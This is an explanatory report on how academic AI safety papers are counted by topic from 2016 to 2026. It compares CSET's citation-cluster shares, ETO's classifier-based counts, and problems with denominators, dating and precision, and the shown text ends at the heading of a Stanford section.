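# Counting academic AI safety papers by topic, 2016 to 2026

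## What is being counted, and how is a topic's share worked out?

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from failing or causing harm. Academics publish it in conference proceedings, in journals and on preprint servers, mostly alongside other machine-learning work, and there is no accepted rule for which papers belong to the field. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University points out that the leading research repositories have no single category for it. Anyone who wants to know how large the field is, or what topics it covers, has to collect papers and sort them. Several groups have done so, using citation maps, research databases, the subject labels on the preprint server arXiv, conference proceedings and hand-picked collections.

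Their counts bear on a common claim that academic safety research changed its main topics between 2016 and 2026. On this account, it began the decade mainly studying robustness (whether a barely visible change to a picture could fool an image classifier) and reward learning (getting a machine to pick up the goal people had in mind). By the end, it mainly studied how to align language models with people's intentions, how attackers get round that alignment, and what goes on inside the models. *Whose Safety?*, a 2026 study of conference papers by Silva and Serena Oduro, makes a recent version of this claim, linking a change of topics between 2020 and 2025 to the field's move towards large language models. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an essay based on a table of 323 dated events, disputes a simpler account in which philosophers raised the alarm, language models arrived and researchers then turned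 to alignment.

### The six topics

Six topics carry most of the claim. Each is easier to grasp from a question that someone working on it has asked.

- Adversarial robustness is work on inputs designed to make a model fail, and on defences against them. One example comes from a list of much-cited papers in a literature review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), *AI Safety for Everyone*: can a classifier hold up if its training always includes the worst small change to each input?
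- Reward specification is work on giving a system the intended goal, including learning a reward function (the score the system tries to maximise) from people. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues asked in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) how a robot can work out what a person wants while the two act together and only the person knows the reward.
- RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked whether such training makes a language model more useful than sheer size does. Human raters preferred their model of 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3, which has 175 billion, as *From Vanishing Gradients to Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) recounts.
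- A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce what it was trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues (2023) asked why safety training fails against such inputs. They proposed two reasons: the aim of being helpful can collide with the aim of avoiding harm, and safety training may not extend to every encoding or subject the model can handle.
- Safety evaluation measures dangerous abilities or unsafe behaviour in a model. Phuong and colleagues, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), asked whether current models could already do things such as deceive people or break into computers.
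- Interpretability is work on understanding how a model produces its outputs. (Some counts separate it from explainability, which serves the users of a system.) Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's list includes work on "concept activation vectors", which asks whether an image network draws on a human idea, stripes for instance, when it labels a picture as a zebra.

These topics overlap. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model fail, so jailbreak papers could count as adversarial robustness. RLHF usually learns a reward function from people, so RLHF papers could count as reward specification. In the event table behind *A genealogy of AI safety*, reward modelling has no separate event after 2017, but its publications continue to 2025 under the name RLHF, so some of the movement between topics is a change of label.

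### Two denominators

A topic share is the number of papers on one topic divided by a stated total. That total may be all safety papers or all papers in the corpus, the whole set from which the count is made. Shares are useful because machine learning as a whole has grown so fast. The ten conferences in Silva's corpus accepted 6,946 papers with usable abstracts in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so the number of papers on a topic could have nearly tripled while its share of the corpus stayed the same.

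The choice of total can reverse the direction of a trend. Take an invented field:

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness papers | 60 | 200 |
| All safety papers | 100 | 1,000 |
| All papers in the corpus | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Robustness as a share of safety papers | 60% | 20% |
| Robustness as a share of all papers | 0.6% | 1.0% |

The number of robustness papers grew 3.33-fold, but their share of safety research fell from 60% to 20% because safety research grew tenfold over the same period. A topic's share is multiplied by the topic's growth divided by the total's growth, so it falls when that ratio is below one. For robustness, the ratio is 3.33 divided by 10, or one third, and 20% is a third of 60%. Robustness rose as a share of all papers, because the total number of papers only doubled.

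Something very like this happened to interpretability in Silva's data. Her group of topics called "interpretability and understanding" made up 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 and 32.5% in 2025, which reads like a decline. But there were 34 safety papers in the first year and 1,282 in the last, so the group went from 19 papers to about 417. Against all accepted papers it rose from roughly 0.3% to 2.1%. (With a base of 34, each paper is worth three percentage points, so nobody should lean hard on the 2020 figure.)

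The two totals also give different measures of a topic's importance. A topic can dominate safety research and still be a tiny part of machine learning, because safety is a small field. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* describes it as growing fast but "still a drop in the bucket" of AI research.

A topic's share of papers can fall even if no researcher leaves the topic. In the invented field, all the early robustness authors could still be working on robustness, and publishing more than before. The share fell because the number of papers on other topics rose from 40 to 800, and newcomers could have written nearly all of the additional papers. Showing that researchers left would require tracking named authors over the years. The same is true of showing that they stayed, since a topic's paper count could hold steady even if all its authors had changed.

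It is also unclear what would count as leaving a topic. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of adversarial robustness research and treats the work on language models as a fresh start on the same problem that risks repeating old errors, such as ad hoc defences that only seemed to work. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2017 and jailbroke chatbots in 2024 may have changed category in a count while doing much the same job.

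### From a pile of papers to a number

To compute a topic's share, people first have to choose a corpus, remove duplicates, decide which papers are about safety, and give each one a topic, an institution and a year. Every step requires judgement, and different people make different choices.

Corpora differ enormously in size. The corpus described in ETO's *Documentation* merges five sources and contains more than 280 million scholarly articles from all fields, including preprints. Silva used 69,290 main-track papers from ten conferences and left out workshops, journals and preprints. On 1 November 2023, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large indexes of mostly peer-reviewed work, for AI terms combined with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They then added papers by following citations from 11 influential papers.

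Duplicates arise because the same paper may appear on arXiv, in conference proceedings and in a university's repository. ETO treats two entries as one article if they match on two of the following: title, abstract, reference list, and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers register for a paper). One of those matches is enough if the year or the authors' surnames also agree. Nearly identical text from the same year also counts as a match. A preprint that is retitled and rewritten before publication may meet none of these criteria, in which case it is counted twice.

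Screening papers for relevance to safety removes far more of them than deduplication does. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh had 2,783 papers after removing duplicates, and kept 383 after reading titles and abstracts, then full texts. Nobody can do that for millions of articles, so the larger counts use a classifier, a program that labels each paper, usually from its title and abstract. Silva's classifier was a large language model (LLM) with written instructions for sorting papers into categories.

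The definition of safety also varies. ETO's is deliberately broad and covers robustness, explainability, reward specification, alignment and unwanted bias. Silva's is narrower. It classes an attack on a language model as safety, but puts robustness in a narrow image model in a separate "reliability" class. This rule by itself tilts the safety total towards language models.

A count can give each paper one topic label or several. If each paper gets one, the topics' shares add up to 100%, so a rise in one forces a fall in another. Allowing several labels means the shares can total more than 100% and every topic can rise at once. Many papers fit more than one topic. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) is about jailbreaks, but its authors also place it among work on alignment training, safety benchmarks and red teaming (the deliberate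 search for a model's weaknesses). Categories may also group papers differently from the six topics used here. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sort papers by the risk they address, so they put a paper on training language models to follow instructions from human feedback in the same group as one on inverse reinforcement learning, under "lack of control enforcement".

Assigning papers to institutions requires matching authors' stated affiliations with known organisations. It also requires a rule for joint work. For example, ETO's *AI safety* page counts an article towards a country if at least one author is from an organisation there.

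### Precision and recall

A classifier can include papers that are not about safety and miss papers that are. To measure both errors, people label a sample of papers and compare their labels with the classifier's. If they judge 20 of 100 papers to be about safety and the classifier picks out 24 of the same 100, at least 4 of its picks are papers they judged not to be about safety.

| | Reader: safety | Reader: not safety | Total |
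|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier: safety | 18 | 6 | 24 |
| Classifier: not safety | 2 | 74 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Precision is the fraction of papers labelled safety that are safety papers by the human standard, here 18 of 24, or 75%. Recall is the fraction of safety papers, by the same standard, that the classifier finds, here 18 of 20, or 90%. Overall accuracy would be a poor substitute because a program that labelled nothing as safety would still classify 80 of 100 papers correctly, compared with 92 for the classifier.

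The classifier's count equals the human count multiplied by recall and divided by precision, so here it is 20 × 0.90 ÷ 0.75 = 24. ETO reports a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% for its safety classifier. If those rates held across its whole corpus, its total would be about 9% higher than a human count. The difference would be that small because two larger errors partly cancel. About a quarter of the labelled articles would not belong, and about a fifth of the real ones would be missing. How much these errors distort a trend depends on how the rates differ between topics and years.

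Silva accepted lower precision in her first pass to get higher recall. She told the model to keep a paper when in doubt, because the second pass could remove papers but not restore them. The first pass kept 3,172 papers, and the second confirmed 2,182 of them as safety papers.

### Which year does a paper belong to?

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors post online, often before peer review. An accepted paper has passed peer review at a conference or journal. A database record is an entry with a paper's title, authors and date, and may draw on either version. The free research catalogue OpenAlex takes records from publishers' registrations, repositories such as arXiv and the open web, according to its help page *How we add new works*. It then merges duplicate records into a single "work", which must have a single date.

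Hendrycks and colleagues posted *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* in August 2020, and the conference ICLR published it in 2021. ETO uses the earliest year in its sources, so it counts this as a 2020 paper. According to its *Attributes* page, OpenAlex uses the date of the primary version, the copy closest to the final published one, though other copies may be earlier. If the conference version is the primary one, OpenAlex dates the same paper to 2021. A one-year difference matters when growth is this steep. Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024, and counting by preprint date would move part of that increase into 2023.

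Some publication dates in OpenAlex are wrong. Srivatsa (2025), in *Older works referencing newer works*, a thread on OpenAlex's user forum, asked why an article from 2020 appeared to cite one from 2025. The cited paper was "Attention Is All You Need", which appeared at a conference in 2017. Other users traced the error to a preprint server that had registered copies of the paper with their upload dates, which OpenAlex then used. Mongeon, Hare and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies*, compare publication years and other details in OpenAlex's records with those in Web of Science.

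Counts for the latest years also tend to be too low, because databases take time to add new publications. ETO warns that its data for recent years are incomplete, and Silva left out 2026 because several proceedings had not yet come out. A dip at the end of a chart may only reflect this delay. The delay affects shares less than counts, provided that every topic is missing papers at about the same rate.

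## What did citation maps find before ChatGPT?

In February 2022, nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, published *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022). Toner and Acharya searched a citation map of the world's scientific literature for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. They identified eight groups of papers, with 15,197 papers in total. About 40% of the papers were in robustness groups, 33% in interpretability groups and 27% in reward-learning groups.

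Toner and Acharya's brief supports the common account that safety research started out on robustness, but not that it also started out on reward learning. Interpretability was already larger than reward learning, and all the reward-learning groups they found came from research on how people and robots interact.

### How a citation map groups papers

CSET built its map by grouping papers into citation clusters, without assigning any paper a topic. CSET's *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI* defines a citation cluster as a group of publications that cite one another more than they cite publications in other groups. People work out what a cluster is about afterwards, by looking at the papers in it.

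*AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) describes how CSET made the early version of the map. The researchers merged four large databases and started with the roughly 55 million articles that had at least one reference and at least one citation. They used the Leiden algorithm to divide this network into clusters that maximise modularity, a measure of how much denser the links inside clusters are than they would be if articles were assigned to clusters at random. The researchers tried 20 values of the resolution, a setting that controls how finely the network is divided, and chose the one that put several hundred articles in the average cluster. They then dissolved every cluster with fewer than 50 articles and moved each of those articles, along with each one they had left out at first, to the cluster it shared the most links with. This gave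 126,915 clusters.

A citation map can find relevant papers that a keyword search would miss. For example, it counts a paper on fooling image classifiers even if the paper never uses the phrase "adversarial example", because it cites papers that do.

A cluster is usually narrower than a topic. Rahkovsky and colleagues checked their clusters against review articles, reasoning that the author of a review has already gathered the literature on one subject. On average, only about 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Counting a topic by its clusters is therefore likely to miss papers, possibly a lot of them.

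### From 25 search terms to eight clusters

Toner and Acharya drew up 25 search terms from three documents that summarise safety research and from the papers those documents cite. The three documents were a 2018 post by DeepMind researchers, a list of example topics for a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and a 2018 literature review. Ten of the terms were for robustness (including "adversarial example", "safe exploration" and "error correction"), three for interpretability ("interpretab\*", "explainab\*" and "transparency", where the asterisk stands for any ending), and nine for reward learning (including "inverse reinforcement learning", "human feedback" and "wireheading"). The other three were general: "AI alignment", "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence".

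Next they picked out the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of these terms and at least 50% were about AI. The 5% bar is low because the terms only had to identify promising clusters, and people could throw out the bad ones later.

In the third step, Toner and Acharya read the titles of 20 to 30 papers from the previous five years in each of the 42 clusters: the ten most cited, the ten with the most citation links inside the cluster, and up to ten reviews. They kept 13 clusters and dropped those that were mainly about other topics, including electronic health records, visual navigation and spelling correction (presumably included because of the phrase "error correction").

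Finally, they drew a random sample of papers from each of the 13 clusters, read the titles and abstracts, and estimated what fraction was relevant to the topic. They discarded any cluster below 40%, which left eight.

The choice of 40% as the cut-off hardly affected which clusters were kept. The five clusters that failed were between 12% and 28% relevant, and the weakest of the eight that passed was 56% relevant even on the lower of the brief's two estimates, so any cut-off from 29% to 56% would have kept the same eight. All five rejected clusters were candidates for interpretability, and restoring them would add roughly 530 relevant papers and raise that topic's relevance-weighted share from 33% to 36%. The choice of search terms and the reading of titles, which removed 29 of the 42 clusters, mattered far more.

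### The shares, raw and weighted

| Topic | What the cluster mostly holds | Papers | Estimated relevance | Relevant papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples: attacks and defences | 4,406 | 96% | 4,230 |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, tampering with training data, hidden backdoors, some cybersecurity | 967 | 82% | 793 |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying machine-learning systems | 781 | 79% | 617 |
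| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% | 3,028 |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% | 1,172 |
| Reward learning | Robots learning from people, mostly from demonstrations | 2,252 | 68% | 1,531 |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning, human feedback, demonstrations | 1,352 | 81% (appendix: 56%) | 1,095 (757) |
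| Reward learning | People training robots by teaching and feedback | 435 | 62% (appendix: 59%) | 270 (257) |

The last column is the number of papers multiplied by the estimated relevance, because some clusters contain more off-topic papers than others. Nearly everything in the big adversarial cluster is robustness research, while about a third of the largest reward-learning cluster is ordinary robotics.

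Two of the relevance figures differ between the brief's main text and its appendix, and Toner and Acharya do not explain why. The smaller discrepancy, 62% against 59%, is within the margin of error, since they chose their sample sizes to give each estimate a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus ten percentage points. The larger one, 81% against 56%, is too big for that margin to explain, because the intervals (71% to 91% and 46% to 66%) do not overlap. One of those two figures is probably a mistake or a leftover from an earlier round of screening.

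| Way of counting | Robustness | Interpretability | Reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers in the eight clusters | 40.5% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Weighted, main-text relevance | 44.3% | 33.0% | 22.7% |
| Weighted, appendix relevance | 45.5% | 33.9% | 20.6% |
| Weighted, main-text relevance, without the largest reward-learning cluster | 50.3% | 37.5% | 12.2% |

The discrepancy changes the figure for reward learning by about two points. The order of the three topics also holds with the main-text figures, even if every estimate is off by its full ten points in the least favourable direction.

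The last row shows a much larger uncertainty, over whether to include "learning from demonstrations". In this work, a robot watches someone do a task and tries to copy it. Toner and Acharya call including it a borderline decision, because much of the work did not seem to be heading towards richer reward functions. Learning from demonstrations makes up most of their largest reward-learning cluster. Without that cluster, reward learning would be 12% of the field, about half the main-text figure.

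These are all shares of a total that covers only three topics. The brief has no category for safety evaluation or for the alignment of language models, so it could not measure the size of either. Toner and Acharya also compared their total with the nearly 2,000 clusters that were more than half AI papers. Those clusters held over 1.9 million papers, which puts the eight safety clusters at about 0.8% of AI research.

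### How each topic grew

The shares above combine papers from all years. The brief charts change over time with a line for each region and describes the lines' shapes in words.

The robustness clusters contained almost no papers before 2014. The number of papers grew slowly from around 2015 and sharply from around 2017, with rapid increases in both the United States and China between 2018 and 2020. The two most cited papers in these clusters are early ones on adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that changes too small to see could make a network classify an image of a school bus as an ostrich. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation for such errors in 2015, in a paper that had more than 6,000 citations by the time of the brief.

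Most robustness papers are about adversarial examples. The cluster devoted almost entirely to them has 72% of the robustness papers, or 75% after weighting for relevance, and the other two robustness clusters also include some papers on adversarial examples. The first cluster has 29% of all 15,197 papers, more than the three reward-learning clusters combined.

Interpretability also grew quickly in the second half of the 2010s. Its most cited paper, by Zeiler and Fergus in 2014, introduced a way to visualise what happens inside an image-recognition network. It has more than twice as many citations as the next most cited paper. The European Union was a close second to the United States in this area, with China far behind. Toner and Acharya suggest that European privacy law may have helped, since the prospect of a legal "right to explanation" gave researchers a reason to work on explaining automated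 decisions.

Reward learning grew more steadily, from a higher base in the early 2010s. Its three most cited works date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, well before the deep learning boom. Acharya (2022) summarized the brief for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*. Acharya dates the faster growth of robustness and interpretability from roughly 2017 and calls reward learning's growth less explosive.

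Robustness grew from almost no papers to become the largest topic, so its share of each year's papers must have risen steeply during the decade. Reward learning began with more papers and grew more slowly, so its share probably fell. If so, the mix of topics was changing well before chatbots arrived, partly away from reward learning in robotics and towards attacks on classifiers.

Rahkovsky and colleagues expected all three topics to keep growing. They forecast which clusters would increase their share of world science by at least 8% a year between May 2020 and May 2023, and listed the top five in each branch of AI. "Interpretable machine learning" came first in general AI, "adversarial neural networks" fourth in computer vision and "imitation learning" second in robotics. None of these clusters was on the list for natural language processing (NLP), the branch that deals with text and speech.

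### What the search missed

Toner and Acharya define robustness to include failures that nobody causes on purpose, as when a model meets conditions unlike those it was trained for. This is usually called distributional shift. They left that term off their search list because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning, but they kept "adversarial example", "adversarial learning" and "machine learning security", so it is not surprising that the clusters they found are mostly about attacks. They suggest that the prestige of adversarial examples may have drawn attention away from related problems. That could be true, but their search terms would have produced a similar result anyway. ETO's later list of notable safety research clusters included out-of-distribution detection (spotting inputs unlike the training data), a theme for which the brief had no cluster.

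Counting by cluster may also undercount robustness because a search for clusters dense in a topic catches more of a concentrated topic than of a scattered one. *Who Cares About Trust* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) used a later version of the map to study research on trustworthy AI. According to CSET's one-page summary, the words "reliability", "safety" and "robustness" were spread across many AI clusters, while "interpretability" and "explainability" were concentrated in a few. If the same was true of the earlier map, the real lead of robustness over interpretability was larger than the brief's figures suggest.

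Their study also shows how much the results depend on the search terms. According to ETO, Toney and Probasco took their keywords from a US government framework for managing AI risk and kept clusters in which at least 25% of the articles matched. They found 18 clusters, which contained 29,858 articles from a five-year period. Privacy was one of the most prominent themes, though it is not a topic in Toner and Acharya's brief.

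The brief excluded the cluster containing the work closest to today's research on language models. That cluster had 548 papers, mostly on NLP, some of which studied how neural networks represent language. Toner and Acharya judged 16% of them relevant to interpretability, but called that figure especially tentative because they could not clearly separate studying a model's inner workings from simply building better models. Including the cluster would have added only 88 papers, so leaving it out barely affects the shares. But the brief's interpretability figure therefore covers very little work on language models, which makes it harder to compare with counts from later years.

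Toner and Acharya note that reward learning work using deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training of large neural networks) may have ended up in a general cluster on that technique, which they would not have counted as safety. The reward learning research they did find was often motivated by goals such as making a robot more responsive to its user, and they describe the topic as a more awkward fit with AI safety than the other two. So 27% may be too high for research that set out to solve a safety problem and too low for reward learning research in general.

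The search for clusters by technique left out the one where people were discussing AI safety under that name. That cluster of 1,268 papers includes "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that turned worries about AI into a list of technical problems, along with popular books such as *The Singularity Is Near* and work on the philosophy of intelligence. Fewer than half of the cluster's papers were about AI by CSET's measure, so it failed the second step, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is not among the 15,197 papers. Toner and Acharya describe the cluster in an appendix and estimate that 41% of it is relevant, just above their cut-off.

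CSET's *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* warns that keyword queries "run the risk of going stale". This list omits "jailbreak", "red teaming" and "language model", which few people would have thought to include in 2021.

### Why the eight clusters no longer exist

A paper from 2015 can change cluster even though its text and reference list are fixed, because new papers keep citing it and each citation adds a link to the network. If papers on attacking image classifiers and papers on testing neural networks rarely cite each other, the algorithm will put them in separate clusters. If the next thousand papers cite both groups, the groups become more closely linked, and the next run may merge them.

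Chance also affects the map, because the Leiden algorithm involves some randomness. Rahkovsky and colleagues found that the overall quality of their clusters was very stable from run to run, but the membership of the AI clusters was less stable. When they tested their growth forecasts on several versions of the map, the accuracy score for AI clusters ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly, they thought, because those clusters contained different papers each time.

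CSET rebuilt the map in August 2021, after Toner and Acharya had picked their clusters but before the brief came out. CSET's *Defining Computer Vision, Natural Language Processing, and Robotics Research Clusters* says the rebuild linked more data, used a more stable method and gave every cluster a new number. CSET's *Map of Science Updates and User Interface Launch* says that around the same time the underlying collection gained arXiv, the site Papers with Code, and enough Chinese dissertations and conference papers to roughly double its Chinese publications. The announcement reproduced that October in *New Interactive Resource* (Price, 2021) gives about 100,000 clusters, down from nearly 127,000.

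None of the eight clusters kept its old form in the new map. Toner and Acharya name the most similar new cluster for each one (the big adversarial cluster, #3735, corresponds to #2381) and describe the matches as "fairly similar". They do not give paper counts or relevance estimates for the new clusters, so the brief cannot show whether the 40%, 33% and 27% would have stayed about the same.

ETO has since rebuilt the map more than once, most recently in December 2025. The latest version groups papers by similar wording as well as by citations, and its nearly 92,000 clusters do not correspond one-to-one to the previous ones, according to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*. The method has become more stable. ETO reports that fewer than 1% of articles now switch clusters between runs on the same data, but this does not make clusters comparable across rebuilds.

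The map can also hide a change of topic between rebuilds, because ETO puts each new article in the existing cluster that it cites most. If an early paper on jailbreaking a chatbot mostly cited work on adversarial examples, it would have joined the adversarial cluster and not stood out as a new topic. ETO says that the map is a snapshot and does not show how the concepts in a research area have evolved. CSET used a classifier instead for its later safety counts.

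## What do the large research databases show?

CSET's classifier labels each article separately, so an article's label does not depend on which others cite it. ETO publishes the resulting counts in its Research Almanac, an online dashboard of trends in emerging technology. The latest edition implies about 56,000 safety articles for 2019 to 2024, roughly 3% of AI research.

The safety label is a yes or a no and does not record an article's topic, so the Almanac can measure the size of the field but not the share of it that is about robustness or RLHF. A separate page on adversarial machine learning, which ETO added in 2026, is the closest the Almanac has to a topic trend.

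### How ETO labels an article

ETO defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, while causing as little unintended harm as possible. This includes topics such as robustness and alignment, as well as monitoring and control, the testing of deployed systems, user training, and AI that can work alongside people.

The definition normally leaves out privacy-preserving machine learning, purely theoretical ethics, and work that applies AI to outside problems such as crime. It also leaves out research agendas, so it would probably exclude "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which the 2022 clusters also missed. Articles that rely on benchmark gains to justify their work are less likely to count, which could exclude some attack and defence papers. In unclear cases, the annotators were to assume an article did not qualify.

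ETO staff applied this definition to the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. That is only moderate agreement, because two people who each marked a random 30% of articles as safety research would agree 58% of the time by chance.

Because 2,806 examples are few for training a classifier, ETO used weak supervision, in which people write rough rules and software combines their results into provisional labels for articles that nobody has labelled by hand. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the hand-labelled ones and split the set into 15% for developing rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training.

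ETO used 83 rules. Of these, 69 matched keywords, text patterns or date ranges in an article's title, abstract, venue or year, and the other 14 depended on which group of similarly worded articles it belonged to. ETO kept only rules with at least 74% precision on the development set. On average, about five rules applied to each article in that set, and they conflicted on roughly one article in ten.

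In the last step, ETO trained a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns an article's features into a probability, on the provisional labels. ETO measured the precision of 73.1% and recall of 79.8% quoted earlier by testing this model on the validation set. Its other reported scores imply that about three in ten validation articles were about safety, compared with about one in 35 in AI research, so precision in the full corpus may well be lower. An article counts as safety research only if it has an English title or abstract, a separate classifier has already marked it as AI research, and the model classifies it as being about safety.

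### Three releases and a falling American share

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | 55,000 to 57,500 (inferred) |
| Growth, first year to last | 315% | 312% | US 66%, China 365% |
| Share of AI research | 2% | 2% | about 3% (inferred) |
| US share of safety articles | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| US safety articles | about 12,000 (inferred) | about 13,500 (inferred) | 11,829 |
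| Chinese share of safety articles | 12% | 12% | 12% |

The first column comes from ETO's original analysis and the second from ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The total for the third column has to be calculated from the country figures. ETO lists 11,829 articles with an American author and gives their share as 21%. Allowing for rounding, this share and the figures for the other countries in the table put the total between about 55,000 and 57,500.

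The rise from 2% to 3% is partly a result of rounding. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts all AI articles for 2017–2022 at about 1.2 million, which makes the first safety share 2.5% before rounding. ETO's latest country figures imply 1.8 to 1.9 million AI articles and a safety share of 2.9% to 3.2%. Although ETO's definition of safety is wide enough to include bias, Semafor covered the first release as a story about how little safety research there was, judging by its headline, *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*.

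The totals are also a limited measure of yearly growth, because successive releases share five of their six years. If nothing else had changed, the first two totals would differ only by the difference between the 2017 and 2023 article counts, and 2023 alone would need at least 15,000 articles, a third of the second total. ETO reports an especially big jump in 2023, but warns that the latest two years in its corpus may be materially incomplete at any time, so late additions to 2021 and 2022 probably account for part of the increase.

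The fall in the American share, from 40% to 30% to 21%, is even harder to accept as a real decline. Between the second release and the third, the US count dropped from about 13,500 to 11,829, while the period covered changed only by losing 2018 and gaining 2024. If nothing else had changed, Americans would have had to publish about 1,700 fewer safety articles in 2024 than in 2018, yet the third release shows their output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. ETO therefore almost certainly stopped crediting some articles to the United States or stopped counting them as safety articles.

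During that interval, in October 2025, ETO updated its data sources and the model that matches authors' stated affiliations with organisations. ETO says in *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* that the affiliation data are now more accurate. In December 2024, CSET listed six sources, including Web of Science. ETO's current list has five and does not include Web of Science.

ETO's change log has no comparable entry to explain the earlier drop from 40% to 30%. China's share stayed at 12% and Europe's fell from 19% to 18%, so the ten points may have gone to other countries, or to articles for which ETO had no country.

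The American share very likely fell between 2019 and 2024, although the figures of 40%, 30% and 21% can't be used to measure by how much. In the third release, American output grew more slowly than that of every other country in the top ten, and growth rates within one release can be compared because they all come from the same processing.

### Could the classifier create its own trend?

ETO says it used publication year as one of the clues to tell safety work from unrelated work. This is sensible for labelling a single article, since a paper from 2011 is less likely to be about AI safety than one from 2022. But it is awkward for measuring growth, because some of the increase in the count may come from using the year as a clue.

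Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 AI articles are about safety in both 2017 and 2022. If the classifier finds 70% of them in 2017 and 90% in 2022, and wrongly includes 0.5% of the other articles in 2017 and 1% in 2022, it will count 189 safety articles per 10,000 in 2017 and 278 in 2022. Safety research would appear to have grown by 47%, although its actual share of AI articles did not change.

The 74% precision threshold hints that the year rules voted against old articles rather than for recent ones. If about three in ten articles in the development set were about safety, a rule that voted "safety" for every recent article would have had little chance of meeting the threshold, while one that voted "not safety" for every article before some cut-off year would have met it easily. Such a rule would lower the counts for early years, but it would not affect the Almanac's growth figures if the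 cut-off fell before 2017.

The year rules probably do not explain all the growth. AI research more than doubled between 2017 and 2022, while labelled safety research grew about fourfold, so safety's share of AI research at most roughly doubled. For the year rules alone to produce that increase, the classifier would have to be about twice as likely to apply the safety label to a 2022 article as to a comparable 2017 one. Precision and recall for each year would show whether it was, but ETO reports only overall figures.

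Outdated vocabulary in the safety classifier would bias the counts the other way. ETO added the safety label in May 2023 and published its definition that June, so the classifier's rules were written no later than about six months after ChatGPT's release, before most research on jailbreaks. ETO's change log lists later updates to data sources, field classifications and affiliations, but none to the safety classifier.

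ETO describes the rules by type but does not list the keywords, so "jailbreak" may or may not be among them. A jailbreak paper could still get a safety label from words such as "adversarial" or "safety", or from its similarity to other safety papers. How often this happens is unknown, because ETO measured the 79.8% recall on articles it had collected by mid-2023. ETO assigns its newer label for research on large language models by giving an LLM written instructions, which requires no keyword list.

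Both biases could be present without cancelling each other out. A year rule would affect every topic, while missing vocabulary would mostly exclude new work on language models, which is what the supposed change in topics is about.

ETO has released its labels for the articles in OpenAlex and updates them monthly. Each AI article has separate yes-or-no labels for safety, computer vision, natural language processing and large language models. Outsiders can therefore count how many safety articles also carry the vision or language-model label each year. That count would test the move from images to language much more directly than anything in the Almanac.

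### What ETO's data show about topics

Alongside its first release in 2024, ETO searched its citation map for especially prominent and fast-growing safety clusters. It highlighted data poisoning (tampering with a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and out-of-distribution detection. None of these themes is specific to the alignment of language models, although ChatGPT had been out for more than a year. Two of the five concern fairness, which is not among the six topics behind the claim about changing research. ETO has since rebuilt the map, so nobody can track those clusters into later years.

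The adversarial machine learning page is more useful, because it has growth rates that can be set beside those for safety and for AI as a whole. These are the growth rates from 2019 to 2024 for the seven countries that appear in all three of ETO's top-ten lists:

| Country | Adversarial machine learning | AI safety | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −9% | 66% | 35% |
| China | 105% | 365% | 119% |
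| India | 395% | 1,481% | 212% |
| United Kingdom | 23% | 119% | 48% |
| Germany | −13% | 139% | 43% |
| Canada | 42% | 137% | 43% |
| Japan | 12% | 130% | 14% |

Adversarial work grew more slowly than safety research in all of these countries, and more slowly than AI research in all but India. It shrank in the United States and Germany. This is the best evidence in ETO's data that adversarial work declined relative to other research after 2019, and it does not depend on comparing different releases.

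ETO doesn't label all adversarial machine learning articles as safety articles, so dividing the first count by the second doesn't give a topic share. ETO's *Adversarial machine learning* lists 8,984 articles with Chinese authors, but ETO credits China with only 6,772 safety articles in total. At least 2,212 of the Chinese adversarial articles, about a quarter, therefore lack the safety label, even though ETO's definition of safety expressly includes research on adversarial inputs. India's figures show the same mismatch, with 3,848 adversarial articles and 2,327 safety articles.

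The likely reason is that ETO uses two methods. It assigns articles to research fields by comparing their text with Wikipedia's text on each field, and the adversarial page appears to rely on that system. Judging by the country shares, the page covers about 33,000 articles worldwide. Dividing that by the safety total would give 59%, but this would not be a meaningful topic share.

### Stanford's count of conference papers

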